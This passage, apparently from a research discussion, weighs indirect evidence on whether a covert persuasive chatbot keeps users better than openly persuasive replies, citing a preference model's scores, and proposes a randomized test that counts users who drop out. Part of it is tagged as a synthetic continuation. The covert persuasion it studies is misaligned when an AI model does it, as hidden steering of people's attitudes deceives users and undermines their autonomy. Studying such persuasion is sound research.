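The evidence on whether persuasive replies drive people away is only indirect. Velez and colleagues generated openly persuasive replies to 437 messages that people had sent to the covert chatbot. A model used to predict which replies users would prefer scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher. But no person rated these replies, and both kinds argued about the same policy, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would prefer stories to facts.

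A direct test would randomly assign unpaid chatbot users to the information or storytelling prompt and let them leave whenever they like. Researchers would have to measure the attitudes of everyone they assigned, including those who left after one message, because analysing only those who stayed would miss any advantage that a story gains by keeping more people in the conversation.
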